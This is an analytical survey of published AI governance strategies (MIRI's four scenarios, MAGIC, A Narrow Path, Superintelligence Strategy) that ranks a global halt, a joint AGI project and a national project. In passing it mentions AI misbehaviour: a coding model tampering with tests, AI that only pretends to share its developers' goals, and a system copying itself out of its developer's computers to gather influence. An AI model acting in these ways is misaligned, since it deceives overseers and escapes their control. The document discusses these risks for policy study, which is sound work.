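# Global AI halt, joint AGI project or national AGI project: how published strategy documents rank them

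## The options compared and the documents that compare them

Artificial superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies openly aim to build it. Some researchers expect it within a few years, and many doubt that its makers could control it. If both groups are right, governments must choose whether to stop the work everywhere, do it together in one project, try to finish it first, or hold each other back with threats. Between October 2023 and May 2025, five groups of authors published documents that compare these options or argue for one of them. Their rankings differ partly because the authors disagree about how controllable superintelligence would be, and partly because they disagree about what rival states would agree to and then stick to.

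### The danger the options respond to

The usual story begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives the example of a system that could take over any remote worker's job. Those jobs include AI research, so the step from AGI to superintelligence might be quick. AI systems would build better AI systems, which would then do the research faster, in a process called an intelligence explosion.

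Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, nominally equal to a million researchers. They assume a far smaller effect, a tenfold speed-up of the field as a whole, which would still produce ten years of progress in one year.

Timelines are estimates of how many years remain until AI reaches a stated level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites forecasters whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, defended a range of three to fifteen years for superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path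 to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti added that the exact figure matters little because governments would struggle to prepare even in fifteen years.

Speed is more alarming because developers can't write an AI system's goals into it directly. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights until the system behaves well on the tasks its developers set, and nobody can read its goals off the weights afterwards. Alignment is the work of giving a system the goals its developers intend, and alignment difficulty is how hard it is to do that reliably for a very capable system. Today's failures are small. For example, a coding model told to make a program pass its tests might tamper with the tests and leave the program broken, which is a form of reward hacking.

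Loss of control means that AI systems disempower humanity in pursuit of goals people did not choose. Barnett and Scher use the term for humanity losing its say over the future, which is much worse than an operator losing control of one program. This can happen without a revolt. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies handing one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors have done so, until switching the systems off would wreck the economy.

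A superintelligence that does exactly what its owner wants is also dangerous, because it could make the owner's rule permanent. Lock-in is the general term for bad values or rulers becoming permanent. The standard example is a worldwide dictatorship that uses AI surveillance to find every conspiracy before it gets started.

### The four options

A halt is an enforced worldwide stop to the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) until there is good reason to think it safe to resume. Most plans for a halt work by controlling compute, meaning both the specialised chips used for AI and the amount of calculation they perform. Calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one arithmetic step. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP,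 approves and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones alone. People could keep using existing AI. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four times the limit above which the agreement would forbid training.

The word "worldwide" matters in the definition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

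A joint project is one AGI project that several states run together, usually while they forbid or outpace development elsewhere. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe a strict version, in which a single, highly secure facility has the sole right to train advanced models and the member states share the benefits. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for everybody else, which would fall over time as better algorithms drew more capability from the same compute. Scher and colleagues proposed the same number two years later, while conceding that models trained at that scale would by then be more capable. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a looser version, a partnership of "AI bridge powers" that would build frontier models to protect their own sovereignty and competitiveness at a time when the United States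 controls about 75% of the world's AI compute. Such a partnership would add another developer rather than create a monopoly.

The national project is a state-led effort to build AGI or superintelligence before rivals do. In these documents, the state is usually the United States. The project aims for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other actor can effectively resist whoever has it. Barnett and Scher take their version from the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Hendrycks and colleagues take theirs from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has suggested a programme like the Manhattan Project.

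Deterrence needs the least cooperation. States discourage each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Governments can also choose none of these four options and leave development to private companies under lighter or heavier regulation. Three of the five documents compare some form of this default with the other options.

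### The five documents

The MAGIC proposal came first, in October 2023. Jason Hausenloy, then at UWCSEA East, a school in Singapore, wrote it with Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, and Claire Dennis, then at Princeton. They were contributing to a lively debate among policymakers and company heads about what sort of international body AI needed. They prefer a joint project with a moratorium on all other advanced development, but they call it one possible scenario and decline to discuss whether it is politically feasible.

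*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport of ControlAI, followed in October 2024. Its plan for policymakers is first to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, then to set up an international oversight system, and only then to develop powerful AI under human control. Miotti has said the fixed number of years is meant to make planners ask whether their measures would hold that long.

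In December 2024, Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis published a comparison of three strategies, written for people who work on AI governance. Unlike the other documents, it has no fixed favourite. The authors treat regulated development by many parties as the default when alignment is easy and timelines are long, and move towards a national race or a moratorium as those conditions change.

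Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper appeared in March 2025 and uses the language of national security officials. It puts deterrence first, with two supporting policies: keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and strengthening a state's own economy and armed forces.

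Barnett and Scher published "AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" in May 2025. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They wrote the paper for the US national security community and AI governance researchers. Most of it lists about 400 research questions, grouped under four scenarios. They clearly prefer a halt and call the other three scenarios reckless.

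Anyone hoping to add up the five verdicts will find that the authors chose from different menus.

| Document | Options set side by side | Place of a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | One proposal, contrasted with auditing models after training | The proposal itself |
| *A Narrow Path* | One plan in three phases | Part of a later phase, behind the ban |
| Convergence Analysis's comparison | Cooperative development, strategic advantage, global moratorium | No entry of its own; a project by a few allies counts as strategic advantage |
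| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues | Hands-off, moratorium, monopoly, and the authors' own multipolar strategy | A brief variant of monopoly |
| MIRI's scenarios, by Barnett and Scher | Halt, US national project, light-touch regulation, threat of sabotage | A possible sequel to a halt |

None of the five documents compares a halt, a joint project and a national project as separate options on one scale. Those published before 2025 also leave out deterrence by sabotage. Grouping options together can obscure which of them an argument applies to. Hendrycks and colleagues group an international consortium and an American Manhattan Project under "monopoly". Their main objection is that China would not sit idle while the United States built a superweapon, which is a strong argument against the American project but a much weaker one against a consortium that includes China.

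### What sort of evidence this is

These documents contain structured expert judgment. The authors list some options and dangers, then reason from the description of each option to how it would probably fare. The documents include no experiments and no forecasts from people with a track record on the question. Nobody has such a track record, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence or enforced a worldwide halt on AI.

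Barnett and Scher grade each scenario's risks as low, mid or high, and state that the grades are their own analysis and follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. An appendix lists their assumptions, including that China winning a race to superintelligence would be about as bad as the United States winning, because the superintelligence would probably be misaligned either way. A reader who rejects that assumption has little reason to accept the grade for a national project.

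Surveys of experts don't help in choosing between a treaty and a Manhattan Project. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That is decent evidence that many specialists see a serious danger.

Accounts of the nuclear age differ between the documents. In the podcast interview, Miotti credits humanity's survival of that period to deliberate efforts by governments and by scientists on both sides of the Iron Curtain, and he wants similar efforts for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues see the same decades as a standoff in which fear of retaliation kept the peace.

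Most of the authors are also advocates, and several have become more active. Miotti co-wrote two of the five documents, so their shared preference for a ban does not come from two independent teams. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* is an open campaign to prevent superintelligence, and Miotti (2026) argues for a ban to general readers in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Scher and Barnett later helped draft MIRI's agreement, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents as fifteen articles. One of these acknowledges a right to use targeted military force against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. New plans are still being published. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on one from six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 scenario, who want to spread the development of superintelligence over many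 years, perhaps a decade.

The arguments may still be right, but this means they have to be judged on their premises, and a count of who favours which option is of very little use.

### Why alignment difficulty should matter

If alignment is easy, any competent builder gets a machine that does what its owner wants, so the outcome depends almost entirely on who the owner is. Lock-in is then the main worry, building AGI before a dictatorship does looks urgent, and a long halt mostly delays the benefits. If alignment is so hard that every builder fails, the owner's identity doesn't matter, because the machine won't serve the owner.

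To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that success by the better of two builders is worth 100 points, success by the worse one is worth 40, and a misaligned superintelligence is worth nothing, whoever builds it. If each builder has a 90% chance of getting alignment right, having the better one finish first is worth 0.9 × 60, or 54 points. If each has a 5% chance, it is worth 3. A halt that gave researchers time to raise the better builder's chance from 5% to 50% would be worth 45. Whatever values are assigned to the two successes, the benefit of having the better builder finish first shrinks in proportion to the builders' chance of getting alignment right.

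The options are hardest to rank in the middle cases, where developers might succeed if they are careful but would fail if they hurry. The ranking then depends on which option would make developers more careful, which is as much a question of politics as of computer science.

Different views of how hard alignment is can't explain every disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people start a full-speed intelligence recursion, "losing control is highly likely and the default". Barnett and Scher expect much the same of any superintelligence built soon. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium. They argue that armed forces would want the capabilities it forbids and that, without verification, each side would assume the other was cheating.

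## MIRI's four scenarios and the case for a halt

Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Barnett and Scher fear losing control of AI, but they rank a halt first. They base their argument on what happens when developers don't have enough time.

MIRI's paper says that nobody knows, even in principle, how to inspect the goals of a frontier model. Researchers have listed many problems they would have to solve before anyone could trust a superintelligence, and others will probably come to light only as systems grow more capable. Finding and solving these problems is slow work, so a developer in a race will solve the easy ones and press on without solving the hard ones. If the hard ones take decades of research, a lead of a year or two over a rival won't give the developer enough time to solve them.

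The two possible mistakes also differ in severity. If governments halt AI development and alignment later proves easy, people will have waited years for medicines and wealth they could have had sooner. Barnett and Scher think human extinction, which leaves no chance to try again, is the likely result if development continues and alignment proves hard. A person can accept this argument while thinking extinction fairly unlikely, but it only works if governments can bring about a halt and the other options are nearly as dangerous as Barnett and Scher believe.

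### The four scenarios

Barnett and Scher describe four courses that AI development might take in the coming years. They call these scenarios illustrative and expect the actual course to be a mix of them.

In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and later use them. The halt covers a model's initial training, later refinement and deployment. It lasts until the field has good reason to think it can continue without catastrophe.

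In the *US National Project*, the American government takes growing control of domestic AI development, keeps chips and secrets from China, and tries to reach superintelligence first, probably by automating AI research. It then uses its advantage to shut down rival projects abroad. The project might be a nationalised laboratory, a partnership with companies or one favoured developer. Barnett and Scher think the project is very unlikely to overcome all its obstacles, but they include it because they think the government may well attempt it.

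*Light-Touch* is roughly the present arrangement. Company executives decide what to build, and the government helps with security and buys some of the results. MIRI has seen no credible account of how this could last, because it expects governments to step in once AI matters to military power.

*Threat of Sabotage* is their version of MAIM, and they are unsure how likely or how stable it would be.

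MIRI also draws a rough tree of how one scenario might lead to another, leaving out every branch that ends in catastrophe.

### The ratings

Barnett and Scher grade each scenario on four risks, including misuse and war. Misuse means malicious or careless people using AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. War means an AI-related conflict between great powers.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
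|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are MIRI's own judgments. MIRI attaches no probabilities to "low", "mid" and "high", and no weights to the columns. It doesn't defend each cell separately, so a reader has to find the reasons in its longer descriptions.

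A halt scores low on loss-of-control risk because nobody builds superintelligence until researchers know how to steer it. Misuse risk gets a low grade because the monitoring that catches a forbidden training run should also catch terrorists or rogue states using AI on a large scale. War looks unlikely if the great powers set up the system together, with the same duties for each. Lock-in gets a "mid" because somebody has to control the world's AI chips during a halt and could abuse that control.

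By April 2026 MIRI was a little more optimistic about lock-in, calling the risk "relatively low" if countries build the Off Switch together. *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to keep the "mid" rating. It supports giving governments the ability to restrain AI, but raises the concern that many international schemes for doing so would concentrate power, and that unwise ones would cede ground to authoritarian regimes.

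The national project rates worst in the table. It would race through an intelligence explosion with AI systems that might only pretend to share their developers' goals. China or Russia could recognise the project as a bid for dominance and threaten war to stop it. If the bid succeeded, a few American officials would hold power over everyone else, possibly permanently. The project does well only on misuse, because a single guarded programme would leak less to terrorists than a dozen companies would.

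Under Light-Touch, companies race each other with the same poor understanding of their systems. Some release capable models openly, and thieves steal others, which is serious if pathogens are easier to make than to stop. The risk of war is rated "mid" because private firms alarm China less than a military programme would. MIRI doubts the argument that having many developers spreads power more evenly, because it expects great economic inequality anyway, and extortion and other means of seizing power would still be available.

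Threats of sabotage keep AI weak, but mainly while each side fears that the other will dominate it. MIRI rates the risk of losing control "mid" because two states that no longer feared this could still build dangerous systems for profit. It rates the risk of misuse low, but this depends on security that keeps terrorists out while still letting rival spies in. It rates the risk of war "high" because sabotage can escalate from hacking to destroying data centres. MIRI gives no specific reason for rating the risk of lock-in "mid".

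The lack of weights affects only the rank of Light-Touch. The halt does at least as well as every other scenario in every column, so it comes first under any weighting of the four risks. Threat of Sabotage likewise does at least as well as the national project in every column. A reader who fears war most would put Light-Touch second, while one who fears misuse most would put it last.

When MIRI announced the agenda on a discussion forum, readers' main complaint was that the four columns mix disasters of very different sizes. One commenter wrote that "war" could mean a conflict with under a million deaths or the end of civilisation, and "misuse" could mean a cyberattack that does a billion dollars of damage or the death of everyone. The commenter added that many national security leaders already live with a chance of war between the United States and China that most people would call unacceptable,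 so they may have to trade one of these risks against another.

A commenter in the thread accepted that the agenda conflates the two scales. The commenter ranked loss of control as the worst outcome, then perhaps lock-in, then misuse and war, and doubted that the right decision-makers were close to making such trade-offs. The complaint is fair, but the halt still ranks first because no other scenario beats it in any column. The conflation makes the table a poor guide for a government that has ruled out a halt and is deciding what to do next.

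A bigger weakness is that the halt seems to be graded as if it works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback in a separate column, but the difficulty doesn't lower any grade. The national project's grades, by contrast, include the ways it could go wrong. If the great powers agreed to a halt, began to suspect each other of hiding chips, and abandoned it after five years, few people would grade the risk of war "low". The team's later draft agreement allows military force as a last resort, so even the team's own version of a halt would stay peaceful only if hardly anyone violated it.

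### Why they ask for an Off Switch first

Barnett and Scher were confident in a halt but did not ask for one straight away, because they judged in May 2025 that there was too little agreement and political will. Their main request was that humanity preserve the option to halt. They call this option the Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide on demand.

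The technical part of the off-switch is the ability to locate AI chips, tell what they are doing, and shut them down. The legal and institutional part settles who may give the order. The paper mentions the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as candidates. It also describes several levels, so that an order could stop only some activities or last only some months. The first working version might cover only the United States. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony available on openparliament.ca, that building an off-switch doesn't mean shutting down all AI development.

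Asking governments to build the ability to halt AI development before asking them to halt it has a clear political advantage, because people can support it without agreeing about misaligned AI. An official who worries only about terrorists with biological weapons also wants to know who has large numbers of chips and what they use them for. Governments would also need years to build this ability, so starting in an emergency would be too late.

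*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) strengthened the practical reason by examining how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. AI hardware could spread to too many places, better algorithms could reduce the hardware needed for dangerous work, or a developer could release a catastrophically dangerous model that nobody can recall. Because researchers understand AI development so poorly, governments may not know when they pass the point of no return. Barnett therefore recommends acting early and argues that the measures would cost relatively little today.

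Historical precedents give modest support for a halt. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They concede that the banned technologies usually had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful, economically and militarily, up to the point where development has to stop. Data centres also have many innocent uses, so inspectors would have to watch them more closely than the earlier technologies.

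The Off Switch is not an entirely neutral request, because even a government that never expects to use it must let others see what its data centres are doing. A government that hopes to win the race has a good reason to refuse. Governments that have the switch must still decide when to use it, since a false alarm would be expensive and acting too late would be fatal. MIRI's 2025 paper said that plans for an Off Switch still lacked a concrete goal, and one of its open questions was whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has since filled in some of the design. Its *Research* page lists a July 2025 paper on the technical measures a halt would need and the draft agreement from November.

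MIRI has not always put the Off Switch first. Its 2024 communications strategy stated the blunter objective of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its April 2026 summary of the agenda, MIRI moved closer to that objective, calling a global halt the "only sufficient response" and recommending starting with an Off Switch if a halt isn't yet politically feasible. It also replaced the ratings table with verdicts in prose, including a harsher one on the national project. MIRI argues that even if the United States beat every other country to superintelligence and used it to gain power, the AI systems would eventually end up with that power themselves.

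The two versions differ mostly in emphasis. Both include a halt and an Off Switch, but the 2025 agenda opens with a request for a capability, while the 2026 summary says that nothing short of a halt is enough.

### From an emergency to a long moratorium

Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages. The first, *acute risk mitigation*, deals with an emergency that is already happening. For example, an AI system might copy itself out of its developer's computers and begin to gather money and influence. Responders would have to find the copies and shut them down while keeping power grids and financial markets from failing. If people survive, the emergency might serve as a warning shot, alerting the world to the danger.

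MIRI doesn't count on a warning shot. Evidence that alarms one person often doesn't alarm another, and governments might respond with small local fixes. How far warning shots will help is still an open question within MIRI. In August 2026, its Technical Governance Team published a framework on the *MIRI TGT Blog* for predicting which warning shots would lead to an effective response. Governments could also halt before anything goes badly wrong, and MIRI argues that they should halt sooner because a warning may never come.

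A short pause of months to years comes next. It is meant to stop the most dangerous work while governments negotiate something more durable. The United States might pause alone at first, and the sacrifice involved would be a believable sign that it took the danger seriously. This only works if American companies are far enough ahead, and MIRI leaves open how large their lead is. If it is small, China has to be part of the pause from the start. In its April 2026 summary, MIRI favours an international pause as probably both safer and easier to achieve politically.

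The last stage is a moratorium that could run for years, decades or, if necessary, centuries. Narrow AI for biology and medicine would continue, and the list of permitted activities would grow as researchers learned more. Some researchers might work on other ways to make people wiser and more capable, such as raising human intelligence directly. The moratorium would have to survive elections, and MIRI says it must be stronger than the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left after a change of president. It would also have to cope with better algorithms, because each improvement lets fewer chips do dangerous work. But MIRI thinks rogue researchers may find it harder to come up with new ideas when they have few colleagues and little compute.

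Such a moratorium would last until people have justified confidence that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe. Nobody can say when that will be, because the field doesn't have even a theoretical roadmap for reaching that confidence.

Governments could reach a halt from any of the other scenarios. From Light-Touch, this would most likely happen because a company notices something frightening in its own systems and asks for a halt, or because a warning shot changes US officials' minds. Export controls and rules that make companies disclose their work would make the transition easier. Barnett and Scher can imagine three other ways Light-Touch could end well. One country might gain a decisive strategic advantage and impose controls on the rest, defensive technology might keep everyone safe, or the United States and China might monitor each other while both slowly advance. They think all three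 require alignment to be relatively easy.

A national project could also change course and pursue a halt. It would already have combined most American developers, so there would be fewer to stop, and its engineers could help verify that other countries had stopped too. But its leaders would have to notice the danger in the middle of a race, and then give up the most powerful position in the world. Barnett and Scher suggest watching how developers handle easier versions of the problem. If they can't stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, they will probably also fail to instill more complicated safety properties. MIRI adds that a halt reached this way carries a greater risk of lock-in, since one country would be enforcing it on all the others.

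Mutual sabotage is closer to an Off Switch than it looks. For threats of sabotage to keep the peace, each side needs to see what the other is building and have time to react. States could arrange this by treaty. The Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights over members' territory, and under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the naval powers scrapped existing ships. Rivals who inspected each other's data centres and dismantled some of them would already have most of an Off Switch.

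### What the ranking assumes

Barnett and Scher end with an appendix of points they expect readers to dispute. The ranking depends on some of these far more than on others.

MIRI assumes that alignment is a hard technical problem, and says elsewhere that solving it may take decades. If alignment is in fact easy, the first column of the table matters much less. The halt would still rank first, because its grades for misuse and war are the best or equal best. But the table grades only dangers and has no column for benefits, so a scenario that gives up the technology will always score well. Once the cures and wealth that a halt delays are counted, a long halt is hard to defend if alignment is easy. Easy alignment wouldn't make a race safe, though. MIRI's list of ways the national project could fail includes a case in which alignment is easy but developers in a hurry still get it wrong.

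The most distinctive assumption is that no one wins a race to superintelligence, because the result would probably be misaligned and would cause extinction no matter who built it. MIRI's *The Problem* states this premise more starkly, saying that human extinction is the expected outcome with anything like current methods and understanding. In May 2026 MIRI repeated that catastrophe is the most likely result if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods.

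The claim depends on alignment being hard, so a reader who thinks a careful developer has a fair chance of success must reject it. That reader would rank the national project higher, especially if they think Chinese dominance would be much worse than American dominance. The project's risk of war would still be rated high, and probably its risk of lock-in too, since Barnett and Scher also regard permanent American control as a danger.

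Barnett and Scher suggest in the agenda itself that a national project might gain a large advantage without building superintelligence, by aiming for some specific strategic capability or for AI systems that merely replace human workers. Somebody might therefore win a race that stops just short of superintelligence, even if nobody can win a race to build it. States under a halt would always be tempted to go as close to the limit as they could.

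Governments also have to believe the claim. If the United States and China both believed that winning meant extinction, neither would have much reason to race. Another commenter under MIRI's announcement suspected that most states fear a rival with advanced AI more than they fear misaligned AI. The commenter argued that while this is so, some preparations for a halt could make war more likely. The commenter gave the example of the agenda's interest in concentrating AI development in the United States. This would make a pause easier to enforce, but China could see it as an attempt to get ahead.

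A third assumption is that defence won't keep up with attack. MIRI expects biological weapons to be much easier to make than to stop, and notes that retaliation doesn't deter a terrorist who is willing to die. If MIRI is wrong, Light-Touch gains the most. Its grade for misuse could fall from high to low, and it would then do at least as well as the national project in every column. It still wouldn't overtake the halt unless the same defences also worked against misaligned superintelligence, which is a much stronger condition.

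The most important question is whether a halt is feasible. MIRI divides this into a political question, whether enough countries would agree, and a technical one, whether anyone could enforce the agreement. It calls broad support among decision-makers the hardest part of building even the Off Switch. In a later draft, Scher and colleagues judged their agreement technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments put it in place today, but conceded that the political will does not exist.

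A sceptic commenting on MIRI's announcement asked why anyone would expect a long pause to hold when a single country could break it and nobody could easily check. A member of the team replied that these obstacles can change, and that what matters is how many actors could do something dangerous, how long they would need and how visible they would be. If the world got rid of all its advanced AI chips, cheats would have to spend a long time rebuilding in plain sight. This answers the technical half of the question well but doesn't address the political half, because fewer governments will accept a more thorough remedy.

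If a halt is impossible, the table's other three options remain, and Barnett and Scher call all three reckless. Threat of Sabotage would then rank first for anyone who worries most about loss of control. The options are harder to rank if a halt is possible but unlikely to last.

The case for attempting a halt depends on how hard alignment is, as some made-up figures show. Suppose the chance of losing control is 5% under a halt that holds, 60% under a national project, and 70% if governments attempt a halt, fail, and then race faster. Attempting the halt is safer if it has more than about a 15% chance of holding. If alignment is fairly easy and the three figures are 1%, 5% and 10%, the halt needs about a 56% chance. People who expect catastrophe from every other path can therefore reasonably support a halt that will probably fail, while others will first want to see a workable treaty.

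The remaining assumptions mostly affect the national project. If China stayed passive while the United States built superintelligence, the risk of war would be lower. If no AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, the project could succeed technically and still fail to give the United States control over everybody else.

### Where a joint project fits

None of the four scenarios is a joint project. Barnett and Scher mention one only as a possible step after a halt, suggesting a single scientific collaboration like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states run together, as one way humanity might cautiously resume development. They leave the choice mostly to the future because they see buying time as the first hurdle. For the same reason, they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt, since it prevents a bad outcome but leaves people to work out how to reach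 a good one.

MIRI asks what conditions would make it safe to exempt one highly secure and closely monitored AGI project from the moratorium, and refers to the MAGIC proposal for how several countries could share control of it democratically. In discussing the national project, MIRI also asks what might induce other countries to join. A commenter under MIRI's announcement suggested adding a branch to the scenario tree in which national or coalition AIs merge. MIRI's April 2026 summary leaves out the CERN idea.

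The table therefore has no grade for a joint project, and a reader can't safely infer one from another row. The halt gets a low grade for loss of control because nobody builds superintelligence, but a joint project might eventually build it. The national project's high grades for war and lock-in are largely due to one country trying to dominate the rest, which a joint project that included China would at least try to avoid.

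## A ban with one multinational laboratory: MAGIC and A Narrow Path

Barnett and Scher would leave any joint project until after a halt. In the MAGIC proposal, the ban and the joint project start together. States enforce the ban everywhere else while scientists in their joint laboratory continue to work slowly towards powerful AI that people can control. *A Narrow Path*, which appeared a year later, keeps the ban and the joint research but puts 20 years without superintelligence first. Andrea Miotti helped write both documents, and neither presents the ban and the laboratory as alternatives.

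### The four features of MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues object to plans to test AI models after companies have trained them. A model's abilities can grow quickly during training, so an inspection at the end may come too late. Governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to make one, and they want AI regulated the same way. Supervisors would watch each large training run as it happened and abort it if they saw dangerous abilities. Hausenloy and colleagues think this requires a single facility, with everyone else banned from such runs. The facility would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

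"Exclusive" means that only MAGIC may train models with more than a set amount of compute. Governments that sign the treaty would order cloud companies, which rent computing power to almost every AI developer, to refuse larger training runs. The authors think this would require few new systems, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. But developers can also buy their own chips, and in 2023 hardly anyone tracked who had them. Member governments would therefore compile a directory of AI chips and stop exports of the chips, their blueprints and the equipment for making them to any country that refused to sign or broke the rules. Few developers needed monitoring at the time, since the authors quote an estimate by Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model.

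The laboratory's focus on safety means it would try to build AI as safely as possible, even if that slowed its work. Its scientists would look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. They would restrict the current method, in which developers train a huge network and find out afterwards what it can do.

Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The computers would not be connected to the internet, and each scientist would know only part of the work. Staff would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, face prison for leaking secrets, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The suggested host is a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

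They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a big project can keep a secret. It's a poor example because, although the project hid from the American public well enough, Soviet spies inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. A laboratory that deliberately recruits from rival states would find it harder to keep secrets.

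The collective feature is meant to make countries want to join. The United States and China might champion the treaty with a first group of supporters, but they would have to promise early on that every other country could join. A country with no hope of winning a race would gain some say over the technology and a share of the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific discoveries by narrow AI, systems built for one kind of task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later and could do much of the work people are now paid to do, so the members would have to agree on how to divide the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues want the division to be equitable but offer no formula.

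### Where the limit falls

The suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP appears in a footnote, where the only justification is that it suits the compute that leading models used in 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a set of recommendations for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, defends the same number at more length. It describes the limit as around the size of ChatGPT and points out that AI systems already matched people on hard examinations, that some developers expected AGI within a few years, and that new algorithms keep making models more powerful at a given level of compute. Most AI work needs far less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

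These are decent reasons for a limit near the 2023 frontier, but they would support one a few times higher or lower about as well.

Neither MAGIC paper gives the number of models that would exceed the limit. In 2023, only the largest models would have exceeded it. By early 2025, even DeepSeek-R1, known for its low training cost, was over it, and practically every frontier model since then almost certainly is too. The limit would now stop companies from training replacements for the models they already sell.

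Hausenloy and colleagues also offer a variant with two limits. Above a lower "Frontier Threshold", a developer would have to accept close monitoring, reporting and regular audits by its own government. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", training would be illegal by default. Miotti and Wasil adopt the idea but call the limits the "danger threshold" and the "moratorium threshold", and set the second at 10²⁴ FLOP. They are stricter about models between the two limits, which a company could train only after convincing regulators that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.

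MAGIC itself would adjust the limits as algorithms improved. If it set the upper limit too high, somebody could build AGI outside the laboratory, and if it set the limit too low, it would delay harmless work. (Miotti and Wasil have this the wrong way round, presumably by a slip.)

Under this arrangement, one body would do the research, decide what everybody else may do, and help to stop illegal projects. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because those roles conflicted. The split created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose methods Miotti and Wasil present as a model for AI. They don't explain why the researchers and the regulator should share an organisation this time.

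### How the laboratory would proceed

Whether MAGIC ever builds anything dangerous depends on its rule for research. Its scientists would begin by experimenting with systems as capable as the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. They would then try to produce a provably safe system that matched existing models in ability, whereas a company would train a bigger model next. They would do this by improving designs that are easier to interpret and have clearer limits. If that worked, they would slowly make their models more capable. If they couldn't prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

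Under this rule, states could sign without first agreeing on how hard alignment is, whereas most of the other plans require assuming an answer in advance. If alignment is very hard, the laboratory stays at the first step, and MAGIC amounts to a halt with a research institute. If it is fairly easy, the laboratory moves up quickly and the members start sharing the benefits.

Someone would have to judge whether a system had been proved safe, but Hausenloy and colleagues never define "provably safe", and nobody has yet proved that a large general-purpose model is safe. Without a definition, governments would end up arguing about the standard just when they most wanted to declare a system safe.

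Each year of delay also makes the laboratory's first step more dangerous, because it would start with stronger systems. A laboratory founded in 2026 would begin with systems far stronger than GPT-4, and nobody has proved even GPT-4 safe by MAGIC's standard.

Hausenloy and colleagues also describe a second sequence for the work, in which MAGIC starts with narrow systems for science and turns to general-purpose ones only if its systems are safe enough. This is hard to reconcile with experiments on models like GPT-4, which are general-purpose. Perhaps they mean that MAGIC would release narrow systems first and keep general-purpose ones inside the laboratory.

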